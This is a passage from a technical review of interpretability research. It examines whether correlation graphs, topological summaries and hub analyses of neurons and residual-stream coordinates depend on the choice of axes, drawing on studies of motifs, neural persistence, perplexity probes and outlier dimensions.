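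All 12 models are small by current standards, with at most 3 billion parameters, and four are versions of GPT-2, from 2019. The work on quantising LLaMA-2 shows that outliers also occur in larger models, but the matching result could become stronger or weaker with scale.

### Disagreement about single coordinates

Two papers from 2026 draw almost opposite conclusions about how much the axes matter. *Off-Axis, On Purpose* describes a transformer's directions for intermediate concepts as a free choice that depends on the random seed. The "axis" in its title is the direction that the unembedding reads for the predicted token, not a residual coordinate, but one of its experiments is directly relevant to whether separately trained models share axes.

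The experiment used GPT-2-sized models with 125 million parameters that differed only in their seed. After two models were aligned by their unembeddings, which agreed fairly well (R² = 0.81), their concept directions in the middle layers were 89.7 degrees apart on average, compared with 91.4 degrees for a random orientation. Repeating the measurement within one model gave a difference of only about 20 degrees, so noise can't explain the difference between models.

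In a further experiment, researchers chose the axes in advance, drawing a random set for each run. They added a penalty to the training loss, the sum of the squared correlations between different coordinates in those axes. They applied the penalty to the first six layers and also included a fixed rotation halfway through the network during training. Seven of eight runs produced usable models. In those, that sum was 3 to 28 times lower in the chosen axes than in other axes. Scores on two language benchmarks stayed within the normal range, and perplexity rose only from 19.1 to 19.5.

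A developer can decide before training which axes will have few edges in a correlation graph, and the resulting model is about as good as an ordinary one. A sparse graph in some set of axes therefore need not reflect anything the task requires.

These results are compatible with a weak preference for the native axes. An average angle near 90 degrees rules out close agreement between the models, but an effect that accounts for 8% of a matching score could easily fail to show up in that average.

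At the other extreme, Nalagatla argues in *Bag of Dims* that the native coordinates already provide readable features. In this account, a coordinate's sign encodes content and its magnitude encodes confidence. The method runs each vocabulary token through a model in isolation and records the signs of the coordinates. For each of 175 categories, such as animals or emotions, it takes 50 example tokens and finds the coordinates whose signs best separate them from the rest of the vocabulary. It then classifies a new token by counting how many of those coordinates have the expected sign.

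Accuracy is the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a random member of the category scores above a random non-member. Across four language models with 4 billion to 32 billion parameters, the best single coordinate had an average AUC between 0.77 and 0.84, and the full count reached 0.98 to 0.99. Nalagatla compared these results with randomly initialised models, random groups of example tokens and, in a related test, shuffled signs. These controls show that the categories are real and that training matters. None of them rotates the axes, so they don't test whether the native coordinates are better than other coordinates.

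Counting matching signs should also work in rotated axes. If two vectors are θ degrees apart, a random axis gives them opposite signs with probability θ/180. Two vectors 60 degrees apart would therefore have the same sign on about two thirds of 2,560 random axes, compared with about half for perpendicular vectors. Chance variation in these fractions is only about one percentage point, so counting matching signs is enough to recognise similar vectors without special coordinates.

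The same applies to a test that kept the sign of each coordinate in the final vector but set every magnitude to 1. Top-five accuracy in predicting the next token was 60% to 93%, compared with 100% for the full vector. But a random rotation makes coordinates approximately normal, and a long vector with normally distributed coordinates is only about 37 degrees from its vector of signs. Much of the accuracy could therefore survive if the test were run in rotated axes. It might even be higher there, because outliers make the angle larger in the native axes.

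Nalagatla also found that a small neural network classified the categories no better than logistic regression, and took this as evidence that combinations of coordinates add nothing. But logistic regression already uses a weighted sum of all the coordinates, so it can read any direction in the residual stream. The result shows that the categories are linearly readable, which doesn't depend on the choice of axes.

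The causal experiments are more informative. Flipping the signs of a category's coordinates while the model ran lowered the scores of that category's tokens by about 5 to 24 points in most cases, whereas flipping the same number of random coordinates had a much smaller effect. But flipping one coordinate did nothing, and the effect appeared only after about 200 to 500 coordinates were flipped together. A signed pattern over hundreds of coordinates is a direction spread across much of the stream. The experiments are evidence that such directions affect the output, but little evidence that a single coordinate has a meaning of its own.

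The two papers therefore conflict less than they seem to, because counting signs can detect a concept in each model even if its direction differs between models. The matching experiments are the best evidence on whether the native axes are better than rotated ones, and they find a small advantage for the native axes.

### What partial privilege means for edges

Features may tend to align with single coordinates without those coordinates having more edges between them. If each coordinate represented one feature perfectly and the features were independent, the correlation graph would have no edges. Rotating the coordinates could then create edges, cliques and holes, as in the example with four units. A graph in the native axes might therefore have fewer cliques than one in random axes because its nodes are more meaningful. The matching experiments compare coordinates with outside targets one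 at a time, so they don't show whether cliques or holes recur across models.

In running text, most pairs of residual coordinates appear only weakly related. Nalagatla measured how much information the sign of one coordinate gives about the sign of another for 1,000 random pairs in each of four models. The highest value was 0.015 bits. For normally distributed activations with balanced signs, that corresponds to a correlation of about 0.22, too low for an edge at a threshold of 0.4. However, a stream with 2,560 coordinates has about 3.3 million pairs. If one pair in a thousand were strongly correlated, the graph would have more than 3,000 edges, but a sample of 1,000 pairs could easily include none of them.

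An outlier coordinate that is always close to 20 raises kurtosis but has no effect on correlations, before or after rotation, because correlation subtracts each unit's mean. An outlier that varies widely can have a large effect, but mainly in the rotated graph. Suppose 1,280 coordinates are uncorrelated, and one has a standard deviation of 20 while the others have a standard deviation of 1. The native graph has no edges. A random rotation spreads the high-variance coordinate over all the new units and gives pairs a typical correlation of about 0.2, with some much higher.

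An analyst can separate these effects by running the rotated-basis control twice, first on the raw activations and then on activations rescaled so that every coordinate has the same variance. Rescaling doesn't change the native graph, but it prevents one large coordinate from dominating the rotated ones. In the example, the rescaled control gives no edges, the same as the native axes. If the native graph's clique count differs from that of the rotated graphs only in the raw control, the scale of a few coordinates is the likely explanation. If it differs in both, the result depends on how the coordinates vary together, and the analyst can remove the outlier coordinates to see whether the cliques depend on them.

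Graphs that combine several layers need a further check, because a coordinate's role can change with depth. Nalagatla found that the sets of coordinates associated with a category overlapped no more between distant layers than chance would predict. *Off-Axis, On Purpose* reports that concept directions in its models turned by about 29 degrees from one layer to the next. These measurements therefore don't support treating coordinate 847 as the same node throughout a network.

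## What have studies of cliques and motifs among hidden neurons found?

Graphs of hidden neurons can help predict how well a small image classifier will handle new images, and can often be used to recover the true class of an image that the network misclassifies. The activation function fixes the axes of these graphs, so the objection to graphs of residual coordinates largely doesn't apply to them. It is less clear that their topology matters, because for neural persistence, the measure researchers have examined most closely, the variance of the weights gives almost the same information.

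### When do co-active neurons reveal a shape?

In one setting, holes among co-active neurons have a proven meaning. Curto and Itskov (2008), in *Cell Groups Reveal Structure of Stimulus Space*, asked what the firing of a rat's place cells could reveal about the rat's surroundings without knowing where each cell fires. They grouped cells that fired within the same 250 milliseconds and built a complex with one simplex for each group.

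The nerve theorem gives two conditions under which this complex has the same components, holes and cavities as the space the rat explores. As *From Topological Analyses to Functional Modeling* explains, the regions where the cells fire must cover the space, and every overlap between regions must be contractible, meaning it can shrink to a point within itself. Convex regions always meet the second condition, because the overlap of convex regions is convex.

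The complex of co-firing groups can differ from a clique complex. Suppose three cells' firing fields cover a ring-shaped track, and each pair of fields overlaps on one stretch of it. The three cells never all fire together, so their co-firing groups form a hollow triangle, which correctly shows the hole in the ring. A clique complex would fill in the triangle and remove the hole.

Curto and Itskov tested the method on simulated rats in five square boxes with zero to four holes in the floor. In each of 300 trials, 70 circular firing regions covered each box. A trial counted as correct only if the complex matched the box in all five dimensions they computed. Nearly all trials were correct when noise was low, and more than half were still correct when 10% of each cell's spikes fell outside its region.

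They also pooled cells from different boxes. Every pooled trial had higher-dimensional holes, which a flat floor can't have. The complex can therefore also be used to detect when a set of cells does not describe one flat space. *Spatial representability of neuronal activity* uses a related test, the Leray criterion, to check whether the spikes fit a single coherent space.

### Do ReLU neurons meet the conditions?

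A ReLU neuron is active when w·x + b is positive, where x is the previous layer's activation vector, w is the vector of the neuron's incoming weights and b is its bias. The values of x that meet this condition form a half-space, the region on one side of a flat boundary. Half-spaces are convex, so ReLU neurons appear to suit the theorem well.

However, the complex reveals very little if x can be any vector. The neurons cover the whole space except the region where all of them are off, and this region is also convex. Removing a convex region from a space leaves at most one hole or cavity, or splits the rest in two. For example, three neurons in a plane might each be active beyond a different side of a triangle. Their complex has one hole, which only shows that all three neurons are off inside the triangle.

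The interesting holes are those in the data, and real activations fill only part of the space. The theorem then applies to the part of each half-space that contains data, which may not be convex. Suppose the data lie on a circle of radius 1, and six neurons have weight vectors of length 1 that point outwards at 60-degree intervals. The result depends on their bias:

| Bias of every neuron | Part of the circle that activates each neuron | Largest co-firing groups | β₁ | β₂ |
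|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 120 degrees | Two neighbours | 1 | 0 |
| +0.5 | 240 degrees | Four in a row | 0 | 2 |

With a negative bias, the complex is a hexagon with one hole, like the circle. With a positive bias, the hole disappears and two cavities appear that the data do not have. The theorem fails here because two neurons on opposite sides are both active on two separate stretches of the circle, which together can't shrink to one point. A graph with an edge between any two neurons that are ever active together also misses the circle's hole, because it joins all 15 pairs and its clique complex has no holes. Co-firing is therefore more informative when each neuron is active on only a small part of the data.

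Depth causes another problem because a neuron's active region, which is a half-space of the previous layer's activations, can be several separate regions of the network's input. In the earlier network that computes |a| from two ReLU neurons, a next-layer neuron that fires when |a| exceeds 1 would be active both when a is above 1 and when a is below −1. In the gated MLPs of many language models, active regions are not convex even within a single layer. A gated unit's output is positive when its two linear inputs have the same sign, which happens in two opposite wedges of the space.

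In an open box, about 5% to 10% of place cells fire in two separate places. Curto and Itskov handled these cells by splitting each into two nodes, which works if enough other cells cover both places. Their method remained accurate when up to 10% of the cells were of this kind. The proportion that needs splitting could be much higher in an artificial network, since many hidden neurons respond to several unrelated features.

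The inputs must also be varied enough to activate every group that can occur, because a missing group can leave a false hole. Wrongly including a group can also fill a real hole. Curto and Itskov simulated 50 minutes of exploration to sample the overlaps of 70 cells in two dimensions. A hidden layer may have thousands of neurons responding to inputs that vary in many more dimensions.

### Do motifs come from learning or from the layers?

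The main studies of hidden neurons build graphs from weights, correlations, or products of weights and activations, rather than a complex from groups of neurons that fire together. We therefore can't use the nerve theorem to interpret these graphs, and the findings depend on the comparisons used.

Zambra, Testolin and Maritan (2019), in *Emergence of Network Motifs in Deep Neural Networks*, looked for motifs in a ReLU network with 31 inputs, hidden layers of 20 and 10 neurons, and 4 outputs. They trained it on two artificial classification tasks, one with features arranged in a tree and the other with four independent groups of features. They treated each weight far enough from zero as an edge. For each pattern of four units, they computed a Z-score, which is the pattern's count minus its average count in randomised graphs, divided by the standard deviation of the count across those graphs.

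The same two patterns stood out for both tasks and for all three methods of choosing the starting weights. One was the diamond, in which one unit feeds two others that both feed a fourth. Both patterns are also common in the signalling networks of cells, and Zambra and colleagues suggest that the two kinds of network may process information similarly.

The same patterns already stood out before training, most clearly with the two methods of choosing starting weights that led to the fastest learning. Zambra and colleagues therefore worry that the layered design itself makes these patterns more likely, whether or not they help the network process information.

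A rough calculation supports this concern. The network has 860 weights, and the cut-off would keep about 27% of them if they were normally distributed. If a random 27% of the links survive, the network should contain about 330 diamonds. A random graph with the same number of units and links but no layers should contain about 80, and the figure is similar if each unit also keeps its number of incoming and outgoing links. So a layered network can have about four times as many diamonds as a randomised graph without having learned anything.

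Zambra and colleagues say their randomised graphs preserve the network's local properties, but these may not include its layers. A fairer comparison would shuffle links while keeping each one between the same two layers, much like Reimann and colleagues' most realistic control for the rat cortex.

Comparing the network before and after training also keeps the layers the same. Zambra and colleagues did this for patterns of six units, and the Z-scores of different patterns changed in different conditions. But they could not tell whether the differences came from the tasks, the starting weights or noise in training. They also chose their cut-off by hand. The study is therefore better evidence that layered networks contain diamonds than that learning creates them.

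The basis objection is weak here, because the task fixes the axes of the inputs and outputs, and the ReLU fixes those of the hidden layers.

### Does topology add anything to simpler statistics?

In *Addressing caveats of neural persistence with deep graph persistence*, Girrbach, Christensen and colleagues (2023) tested whether neural persistence, a topological measure, provides any information that a simpler statistic does not. Rieck and colleagues introduced the measure in 2019 and proposed using it to decide when to stop training without a separate validation set.

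Neural persistence treats the units of two neighbouring layers as nodes and the weights between them as edges. The calculation takes the absolute value of every weight and divides it by the largest in the network. It then finds the maximum spanning tree, which is the set of edges that joins all the units without forming a loop and has the greatest total weight. If the weights in the tree are w₁, w₂ and so on, then

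NP = √(1 + (1 − w₁)² + (1 − w₂)² + …)

To compare layers of different sizes, researchers divide this by √(n + m − 1), where n and m are the numbers of units in the two layers. A network's neural persistence is the average over its layers. The exponent can differ from 2, but Girrbach and colleagues use 2 throughout.

For example, the earlier weight matrix has 2 and 1 in the first row and 1 and 2 in the second. Dividing by the largest weight gives 1, 0.5, 0.5 and 1. The tree keeps 1, 1 and 0.5, so neural persistence is √1.25, or about 0.65 after dividing by √3. Rotating both pairs of axes by 45 degrees changes the weights to 3, 1, 0 and 0, and neural persistence rises to about 0.90. The measure therefore depends on the axes, but a network with an activation function can't compensate for this rotation.

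Girrbach and colleagues proved bounds showing that neural persistence depends mainly on the variance of the weights and on whether the large weights are concentrated in a few rows or columns. Suppose a 3×3 matrix has four weights of 1 and five of 0.2. If the four large weights form a 2×2 block, they make a loop, so the tree can include only three of them and neural persistence is 0.68. If they are spread out and form no loop, the tree includes all four and neural persistence is 0.57. Shuffling the weights changes their arrangement but not their variance.

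They applied this test to fully connected networks with two to four weight matrices, trained on three datasets of small images of digits, letters or clothing. They also trained linear classifiers, which have only one weight matrix. Shuffling the weights substantially changed neural persistence in the linear classifiers, so the arrangement of the weights mattered there.

In the deeper networks, shuffling the weights significantly changed neural persistence only in the first layer. Girrbach and colleagues ran 216 statistical tests comparing shuffled and unshuffled weights. They found a significant difference in 60 of the 72 tests on first layers and in none of the 144 on later layers. The changes in later layers were mostly smaller than 0.02, about as much as neural persistence varies between training runs.

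Where the arrangement of the weights had no effect, neural persistence was almost a linear function of the logarithm of their variance. Variance also worked about as well as neural persistence for deciding when to stop training. With variance as the criterion, training stopped about two epochs later on average, and test accuracy was slightly higher. This is strong evidence that neural persistence adds little to variance in networks of this kind. Later layers could still have structure, such as motifs or holes, that another measure would detect but neural persistence misses because it is based on a spanning tree, which contains no loops.

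The team then proposed a replacement, deep graph persistence. It standardises the weights in each layer to remove differences in mean and variance. It then gives every path from an input to an output the value of its weakest link, and keeps the highest value for each input–output pair. The new measure did not follow the variance, but it was no better for deciding when to stop training.

A version that also uses activations did better at detecting corrupted images. For batches of 100 handwritten digits with added noise, its detection rate was 79%, compared with 37% for an earlier topological method. Standardising the layers in the earlier method alone raised its rate to 75%, while using whole paths without standardising gave 68%. Using whole paths therefore helped on its own, but added only about four percentage points once the layers were standardised.

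Correlation graphs have not had an equally thorough test. Ballester and colleagues used them to predict the generalisation gap, which is the drop in accuracy from training images to new ones. They built the graphs from 96 VGG-type networks (a standard convolutional design) trained on CIFAR-10 and 54 "network in network" models trained on photographs of house numbers (SVHN). For each network, they used 2,000 training images and 20 samples of 3,000 units.

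They fitted a linear regression to half of the networks, tested it on the other half, then swapped the halves. They repeated this with five random splits. The table gives the average R², the share of the variation in the gap that each method predicted. R² is negative when the predictions are worse than always guessing the average gap. The other three methods won a 2020 competition on predicting generalisation.

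| Basis of the prediction | R² on CIFAR-10 networks | R² on SVHN networks |
|---|---|---|
| Persistent homology of correlations | 0.56 | 0.93 |
| How consistently the network represents each class | −0.05 | 0.95 |
| Accuracy on altered training images | 0.97 | 0.89 |
| Graphs built from internal representations | 0.45 | 0.72 |

The topological method came second in both cases, so correlations between neurons do contain information about the gap. The CIFAR-10 result is less secure. Ballester and colleagues tried 33 combinations of summaries and dimensions and picked the best ones using the same test scores they reported. The top three scores were all above 0.91 on the SVHN networks, but were 0.56, 0.43 and 0.37 on the CIFAR-10 networks.

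The most useful summaries were the average and standard deviation of the distances at which components and holes appeared and vanished. Summaries that emphasised long-lived holes did worse. Ballester and colleagues conclude that short-lived holes, which analysts often dismiss as noise, are relevant to the prediction.

These averages may be close to simpler statistics. Two components merge at a distance of 1 minus the correlation that joins them. In the earlier example with five units, the components merge at correlations of 0.60, 0.55, 0.50 and 0.40, so the average distance is about 0.49. This average measures how strong the correlations in a spanning tree are, much as neural persistence does for weights. The average correlation between units, or the average of each unit's strongest correlation, might predict the gap equally well.

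The summaries also separated the networks into clean clusters by number of convolutional layers or blocks, and the gap depended strongly on depth. A regression could score well partly because the summaries reflect depth. Among networks of the same depth, a larger and less variable merging distance still went with better performance, which is some evidence that correlations matter beyond depth. Adding depth and the average correlation to the regression would show how much the topology contributes.

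A rotated-basis control would test whether the prediction depends on using hidden neurons as the nodes. If summaries from randomly rotated layers predicted the gap equally well, the useful information would probably come from the overall spread of the activations rather than relationships between particular neurons.

Gebhart, Schrater and Hylton (2019), in *Characterizing the Shape of Activation Space in Deep Neural Networks*, built a graph for each image. The size of the edge between two units is the absolute value of the first unit's activation times the weight that connects them, so it measures how much the first unit contributes to the second. They added the edges from largest to smallest and recorded how connected components formed and merged, and which part of the network each component contained.

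They then trained a separate classifier to classify each image from these subgraphs alone. For four small networks trained on handwritten digits or pictures of clothing, it was 80% to 89% accurate, compared with 80% to 98% for the networks themselves. The team also tested adversarial images, which contain small changes chosen to make a network fail. The networks misclassified all of these, but the subgraph classifier identified the correct class for 70% to 83%.

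Gebhart and colleagues interpret this to mean that an adversarial change disrupts the pathways that the original image activates, rather than activating those of the wrong class. In support, they found that the edges added by adversarial changes were not typical of any class. They also compared the adversarial changes with random noise of the same size, which tests whether the direction of the change matters but not whether the graph is necessary.

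A classifier trained directly on the pixels or activations would be a useful comparison. Edges that leave the input depend only on the pixels and fixed weights, so a small change to an image barely changes most of them. An ordinary classifier might also recover the true class, because the attacker chose the change to fool the network, not the classifier. The subgraphs contain information about the image, but the accuracy figures don't show that this information comes from how components form and merge.

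### Rescaling the weights

The scale along each neuron's axis remains arbitrary even when the axes are fixed, because multiplying a ReLU neuron's incoming weights and bias by a positive factor c and dividing its outgoing weights by c leaves the network's output unchanged. This rescaling affects the four kinds of graph differently.

| Graph | What determines an edge | Effect of rescaling a ReLU neuron |
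|---|---|---|
| Motifs | Whether a weight passes a cut-off | Edges can appear or disappear |
| Neural persistence | Weight divided by the largest in the network | Edges change, possibly in every layer |
| Correlations | Correlation between activations | Edges stay the same |
| Single images | Weight times activation | Incoming edges change, outgoing edges stay the same |

If c is very large, one of the neuron's incoming weights becomes the largest in the network, and dividing by it leaves almost every other weight close to zero. The normalised neural persistence of most layers then approaches 1, its highest value, although the network still computes the same function.

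If a neuron in Gebhart and colleagues' graphs has incoming edges of 0.2 and 0.3 and an outgoing edge of 0.5, rescaling it by c = 3 raises the incoming edges to 0.6 and 0.9. The outgoing edge stays at 0.5 because the neuron's activation triples while its outgoing weight falls to a third. The incoming edges now enter the graph before the outgoing one, which can change the order in which components merge.

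Ballester and colleagues' sampling depends on the scale of each unit's activations, even though correlations don't. They were more likely to choose a unit if it had the largest activation in the network on many images, so multiplying a unit's activations by a large number makes it almost certain to enter the sample. The effect is limited because at most 2,000 units can have the largest activation on any of the 2,000 images, so at least a third of each sample of 3,000 must come from other units.

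Two of Gebhart and colleagues' four networks for digits and clothing used the sigmoid, an activation function that gives values between 0 and 1. Sigmoid neurons can't be rescaled in this way, but they have a different symmetry. Reversing the signs of a neuron's incoming weights and bias changes its activation from h to 1 − h. Reversing the signs of its outgoing weights and adjusting the next layer's biases then keeps the network's output the same. An activation of 0.01 becomes 0.99, which makes the neuron's outgoing edges 99 times as large.

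These ambiguities need not invalidate comparisons between networks trained in the same way, because their scales may be similar. They are more serious when the networks differ in optimiser or starting weights, since either can affect the scale of the weights. For graphs of single images, an analyst could subtract each neuron's average activation before multiplying by the weight, then divide each edge by the standard deviation of the receiving neuron's input across the dataset. Neither rescaling nor the sigmoid reversal would then change the edges.

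## Do graphs of residual-stream coordinates survive a rotation?

Two studies of large language models build graphs whose nodes are residual-stream coordinates, and some of their results should hold in any axes. Zheng and colleagues (June 2025, revised January 2026) use correlations between a model's coordinates to predict how well it handles a text. Fernando and Guitchounts (2026), in *Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream*, sort coordinates into communities and relate these to how each block amplifies small changes. Neither paper repeats its graph analysis in rotated axes, even in the appendices, but for several of the results we can work out algebraically whether the axes matter.

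### Predicting perplexity from correlations

Zheng and colleagues train probes to predict a model's perplexity on each text. Linear probes on the text's full correlation matrix reached an R² of about 0.85 to 0.86, compared with about 0.40 to 0.42 for linear probes on the activations themselves. Zheng and colleagues call the matrix the model's "neural topology", but a linear probe on all its entries doesn't use cliques or holes. They note that they have not yet identified motifs or other specific structures in these graphs.

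If the probe used covariances, rotating the axes by Q would not change what it could predict. A probe with weights W in the original axes gives the same output as one with weights QWQᵀ in the rotated axes, because Tr(QWQᵀQSQᵀ) = Tr(WS) for every text's covariance matrix S.

For example, suppose two uncorrelated units have variances of 1.9 and 0.1, and a probe outputs the variance of the first. Rotating the axes by 45 degrees makes both variances 1 and the covariance 0.9. A probe with a weight of 0.5 on all four entries of the new covariance matrix gives 0.5 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.9 + 1) = 1.9, as before.

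Training on the rotated graphs might not, however, produce QWQᵀ, the counterpart of the original probe's weights W. A GPT-2 graph has 294,528 separate correlations, and Zheng and colleagues trained on 8,308 graphs, so many different sets of weights would fit the training data. Ridge regression would give equivalent probes in both sets of axes, because it penalises the sum of squared weights, which is the same for W and QWQᵀ. But Zheng and colleagues used Adam, whose steps depend on the axes, so the accuracy could change somewhat.

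Using correlations instead of covariances also weakens the argument, because it divides each entry by the standard deviations along the current axes. Suppose two units are uncorrelated on both text A and text B, with variances of 1.9 and 0.1 on A and 1 and 1 on B. Both correlation matrices are the identity, so a probe that uses only these matrices can't distinguish the texts. After a 45-degree rotation, the correlation is 0.9 on A and still 0 on B, so a probe can distinguish them easily. Rotation can therefore make a correlation probe better as well as worse.

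The two probes stay nearly equivalent if each unit has about the same share of the total variance on every text, in both the native and the rotated axes. The standard deviations then differ between texts only by a common factor, and the probe's weights can compensate for the fixed differences between units. Outlier dimensions could violate this condition if their variance changes a lot from text to text.

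A linear probe on activations doesn't depend on the axes either, since (Qw)·(Qx) = w·x. So the large gap between the two kinds of probe would probably remain after a rotation. The gap is good evidence that the way activations vary together over a text contains information about perplexity that a linear probe can't get from the activations alone, but not that any particular pair of coordinates matters. The eigenvalues of the covariance matrix, which describe only how widely the activations spread, might predict perplexity nearly as well.

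### Sparse graphs and untrained models

Thresholding breaks the equivalence, because a rotation changes which entries are strongest. When Zheng and colleagues kept only the strongest 1% of edges, R² was still above 0.6. In a GPT-2 graph, 1% is still about 2,900 edges, so this result doesn't show that a few special connections hold most of the information. In rotated axes, each strong edge would reflect a different mixture of the original covariances. A few thousand of these mixtures might predict perplexity just as well, but only repeating the analysis in rotated axes can settle whether they do.

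The first version of the paper has an indirect clue about the role of the axes. Zheng and colleagues trained probes on early checkpoints of two Pythia models and could predict perplexity to a meaningful degree after 8 steps of model training, when the smaller model's average perplexity was still 43,000. They suggest that models may develop informative topology first and then build language ability on it.

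A simpler explanation is that the graph reflects the text. Even with random weights, a repetitive passage repeatedly feeds similar vectors into the stream, which affects the covariances. Random initial weights also have no preferred axes, and eight training steps leave little time for any to develop. In de Varda and colleagues' Pythia models, most of the native axes' advantage appeared after about 30,000 steps. If a probe works after eight steps, it probably doesn't depend on special axes.

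Zheng and colleagues also trained pairs of probes to recognise when graphs from two different models came from the same text. Scores ranged from 0.87 to 0.96, where 0.5 is chance, and they infer that different models develop similar topology. But each model had its own probe, which learned a separate vector for every coordinate, so the probes could match two graphs that shared no wiring. Each graph only had to contain enough information to identify its text, perhaps by topic. Probes trained from scratch on rotated graphs might score as well.

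### Hubs that recur in every text

The degree of a coordinate is the sum of its absolute correlations with all the others, and the coordinates with the highest degrees are hubs. Nearly 40 of the top 50 hubs were the same in every text that Zheng and colleagues examined. They compare these shared hubs to the brain's default network, a set of regions that stay active when a person isn't doing a specific task.

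Which coordinates are hubs depends entirely on the axes, but hubs may recur across texts in any axes. Suppose the stream has 896 coordinates, as in Qwen2.5-0.5B, and one direction has a variance of 400 on every text while all other directions have a variance of 1. In random axes, every unit contains a share of the high-variance direction. Two units with typical shares have a correlation of about 0.31 in absolute value, while a unit with three times the typical share correlates at about 0.50 with typical ones. The shares don't depend on the text, so the units with the largest shares are hubs on every text, and all of the top 50 hubs would recur.

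Recurring hubs therefore show that texts have similar covariance matrices. Zheng and colleagues found the same similarity between academic fields. They averaged the graphs for questions in each of ten fields, and every pair of averages had a correlation above 0.9. Rotation would largely preserve this similarity, because Tr(S₁S₂), the usual measure of overlap between two covariance matrices, doesn't change when both matrices are rotated together.

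The ablation results are harder to explain away. Zheng and colleagues set the top 1% of hubs to zero and tested the models on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam with four options per question. Accuracy fell by 45.4% to 69.8%. They don't specify whether these are percentage points or relative losses, but relative losses are more likely. A loss of 69.8 points would put any model that started below 94.8% under the 25% expected from guessing. A relative loss of 69.8% would lower a score of 80% to about 24%. Either way, some of the models did little better than guessing.

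Setting a coordinate to zero removes one direction from the stream. This can be done in any basis, but the hubs chosen in a rotated basis are different directions from the native hubs. In the example with 896 coordinates, the top 1% of rotated hubs contain only about 8% of the squared length of the high-variance direction, so removing them would leave most of it in place. If the model relies on that direction and it lies along a native axis, ablating native hubs would do much more damage than ablating rotated ones. That difference would be evidence of privileged axes in the statistical sense, but a few large coordinates could produce it regardless of how the rest of the graph is connected.

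Zheng and colleagues also looked for single coordinates with special roles. They fixed the coordinates of Qwen2.5-0.5B one at a time at values from −2 to 2 and identified number 894 in layer 12 as a "STEM neuron". Fixing it changed 3.57 times as many answers to science and mathematics questions as to social science questions. Because they selected it from many coordinates, we would expect it to have a high ratio even if most coordinates had no specialty. A search through 896 random directions would show how high a ratio can arise by chance.

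### Are the hubs outlier dimensions?

Many hubs may be outlier dimensions, which would explain both the stable hubs and the severe damage. Several studies make this plausible. *Rethinking the Outlier Distribution in Large Language Models* (2025) found that one class of very large activations in GPT-2, Llama and Qwen models kept the same magnitude in the same coordinates whatever the input. In *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025), activations in Qwen2.5-1.5B reached about 8,000, and in models with such large values in their middle layers, only one or two principal components accounted for 50% to 90% of the variance there. Zheng and colleagues studied GPT-2 and Qwen2.5 models, and used a middle layer in the larger ones.

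Size alone doesn't make a coordinate a hub, since a constant value has no effect on correlations. But the largest values often occur at the first token of a text, and a single extreme token can create strong correlations. Suppose two coordinates are unrelated and have a variance of 1 over most of a text, but both are m units higher than usual at the first token. Over t tokens, their correlation is

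r = m² / (t + m²).

With m = 20, the correlation is 0.61 for a 256-token text and 0.28 for a 1,024-token text. Zheng and colleagues' correlation formula includes the first token, which de Varda and colleagues excluded from their own analysis because it inflated their results.

The formula also suggests that a probe could predict perplexity without learning anything about the text's content. Longer texts usually have lower average perplexity because later tokens have more context. If text length can be inferred from correlations between outlier coordinates, a linear probe can use those correlations to predict perplexity. Zheng and colleagues' texts vary up to fourfold in length, which is enough for this to matter. Dropping the first token and cutting all texts to the same length would remove this signal.

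An outlier coordinate can have a high degree only if the first token is also unusual along many other coordinates. If an ordinary coordinate differs by only one standard deviation at the first token, its correlation with an outlier coordinate in a 256-token text is at most about 0.06. If it differs by eight, the correlation can be about 0.45. Without measurements of the first token in these models, we can't tell which case they are closer to.

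One of Zheng and colleagues' comparisons counts against the simplest version of the hypothesis, that the hubs are exactly the coordinates with the highest activations. Zeroing the hubs lowered MMLU accuracy more than zeroing the highest-activation coordinates, so the two sets are not identical, though they could still overlap heavily. In a related test on LLaVA-v1.5-7B, a model that also processes images, Zheng and colleagues zeroed 1% of the coordinates, choosing those with the highest degree, those with the highest activation, or a random set. Choosing by degree did the most harm, but choosing by activation also did far more harm than choosing at random.

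The damage fits the hypothesis only loosely. Some researchers think that models use very large activations as constant reference values, in which case zeroing them would disrupt every later layer. In *Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust* (2026), models with 160 million and 290 million parameters, trained with a separate, protected channel for the answer, rebuilt a large first-token activation in a fixed coordinate of that channel. This supports the view that these activations have a function. However, *Transformer MLP Gate Thresholds Are Couplings to a Carried Reference Direction* (2026) cites evidence that suppressing them is not harmful in every model.

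A useful test would be to replace each hub with its average value at that token position instead of zero. This keeps any constant reference value but removes the variation that produces the hub's edges. If accuracy recovered, the damage from zeroing would have come from losing the constant, not from breaking connections between coordinates.

### Communities of coordinates

Fernando and Guitchounts avoid the word "neuron" for their nodes, which are residual coordinates, and describe them as "bookkeeping channels of a shared workspace". *Transformer Dynamics* (2025), an earlier paper by the same two researchers, calls the stream a non-privileged basis, yet reports that single coordinates have strongly continuous activations from layer to layer. This continuity can occur in any basis, because each block adds an update to the stream, and when the updates are small compared with the stream, its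 coordinates change little.

In the 2026 study, Fernando and Guitchounts ran 1,000 passages of text through Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo 3 7B and Gemma 4 E4B and recorded the residual stream at the last token of each passage. Within each layer, they correlated the coordinates across passages and linked each coordinate to the 20 it correlated with most strongly, positively or negatively. A standard algorithm then divided each layer's graph into between 6 and 87 communities, which are groups of coordinates with strong positive correlations to one another.

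This rule gives every node at least 20 edges, however weak, so a rotation changes which units the algorithm joins but can't empty the graph. With 4,096 unrelated coordinates and 1,000 passages, a typical coordinate would have 20 correlations above about 0.09 by chance. Using the last token keeps first-token outliers out of these graphs.

Fernando and Guitchounts compared the communities with each block's Jacobian J, a matrix that describes how small changes to the stream before the block affect the stream after it. Column i of J is the response to a small change in coordinate i, and its length measures how much the block amplifies that change. Rotating the axes by Q changes the Jacobian to QJQᵀ, which preserves its eigenvalues and singular values but not its column lengths. For example, a block that triples changes in one coordinate and preserves changes in another has column lengths of 3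 and 1. After a 45-degree rotation, both columns have a length of √5, or about 2.24.

Much of the paper concerns eigenvalues, singular values and related quantities, and those results hold in any axes. In Llama, for instance, changes made before the first block survive to the end along only about seven effective directions out of 4,096. The results on individual coordinates, however, depend on the choice of axes. For each coordinate, Fernando and Guitchounts computed a participation coefficient, which is 0 if all its edges lead to one community, 0.5 if they divide evenly between two, and 0.75 if they divide evenly among four. Coordinates with high values bridge communities. They asked whether blocks amplify these bridging coordinates more than others.

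| Model | Layers with significantly stronger amplification of bridging coordinates | Median effect size (Cohen's d) |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo, before training | 0 of 32 | 0.01 |
| OLMo, step 471,000 | 14 of 32 | 0.12 |
| OLMo, final step | 24 of 32 | 0.25 |
| Llama | 16 of 32 | 0.13 |

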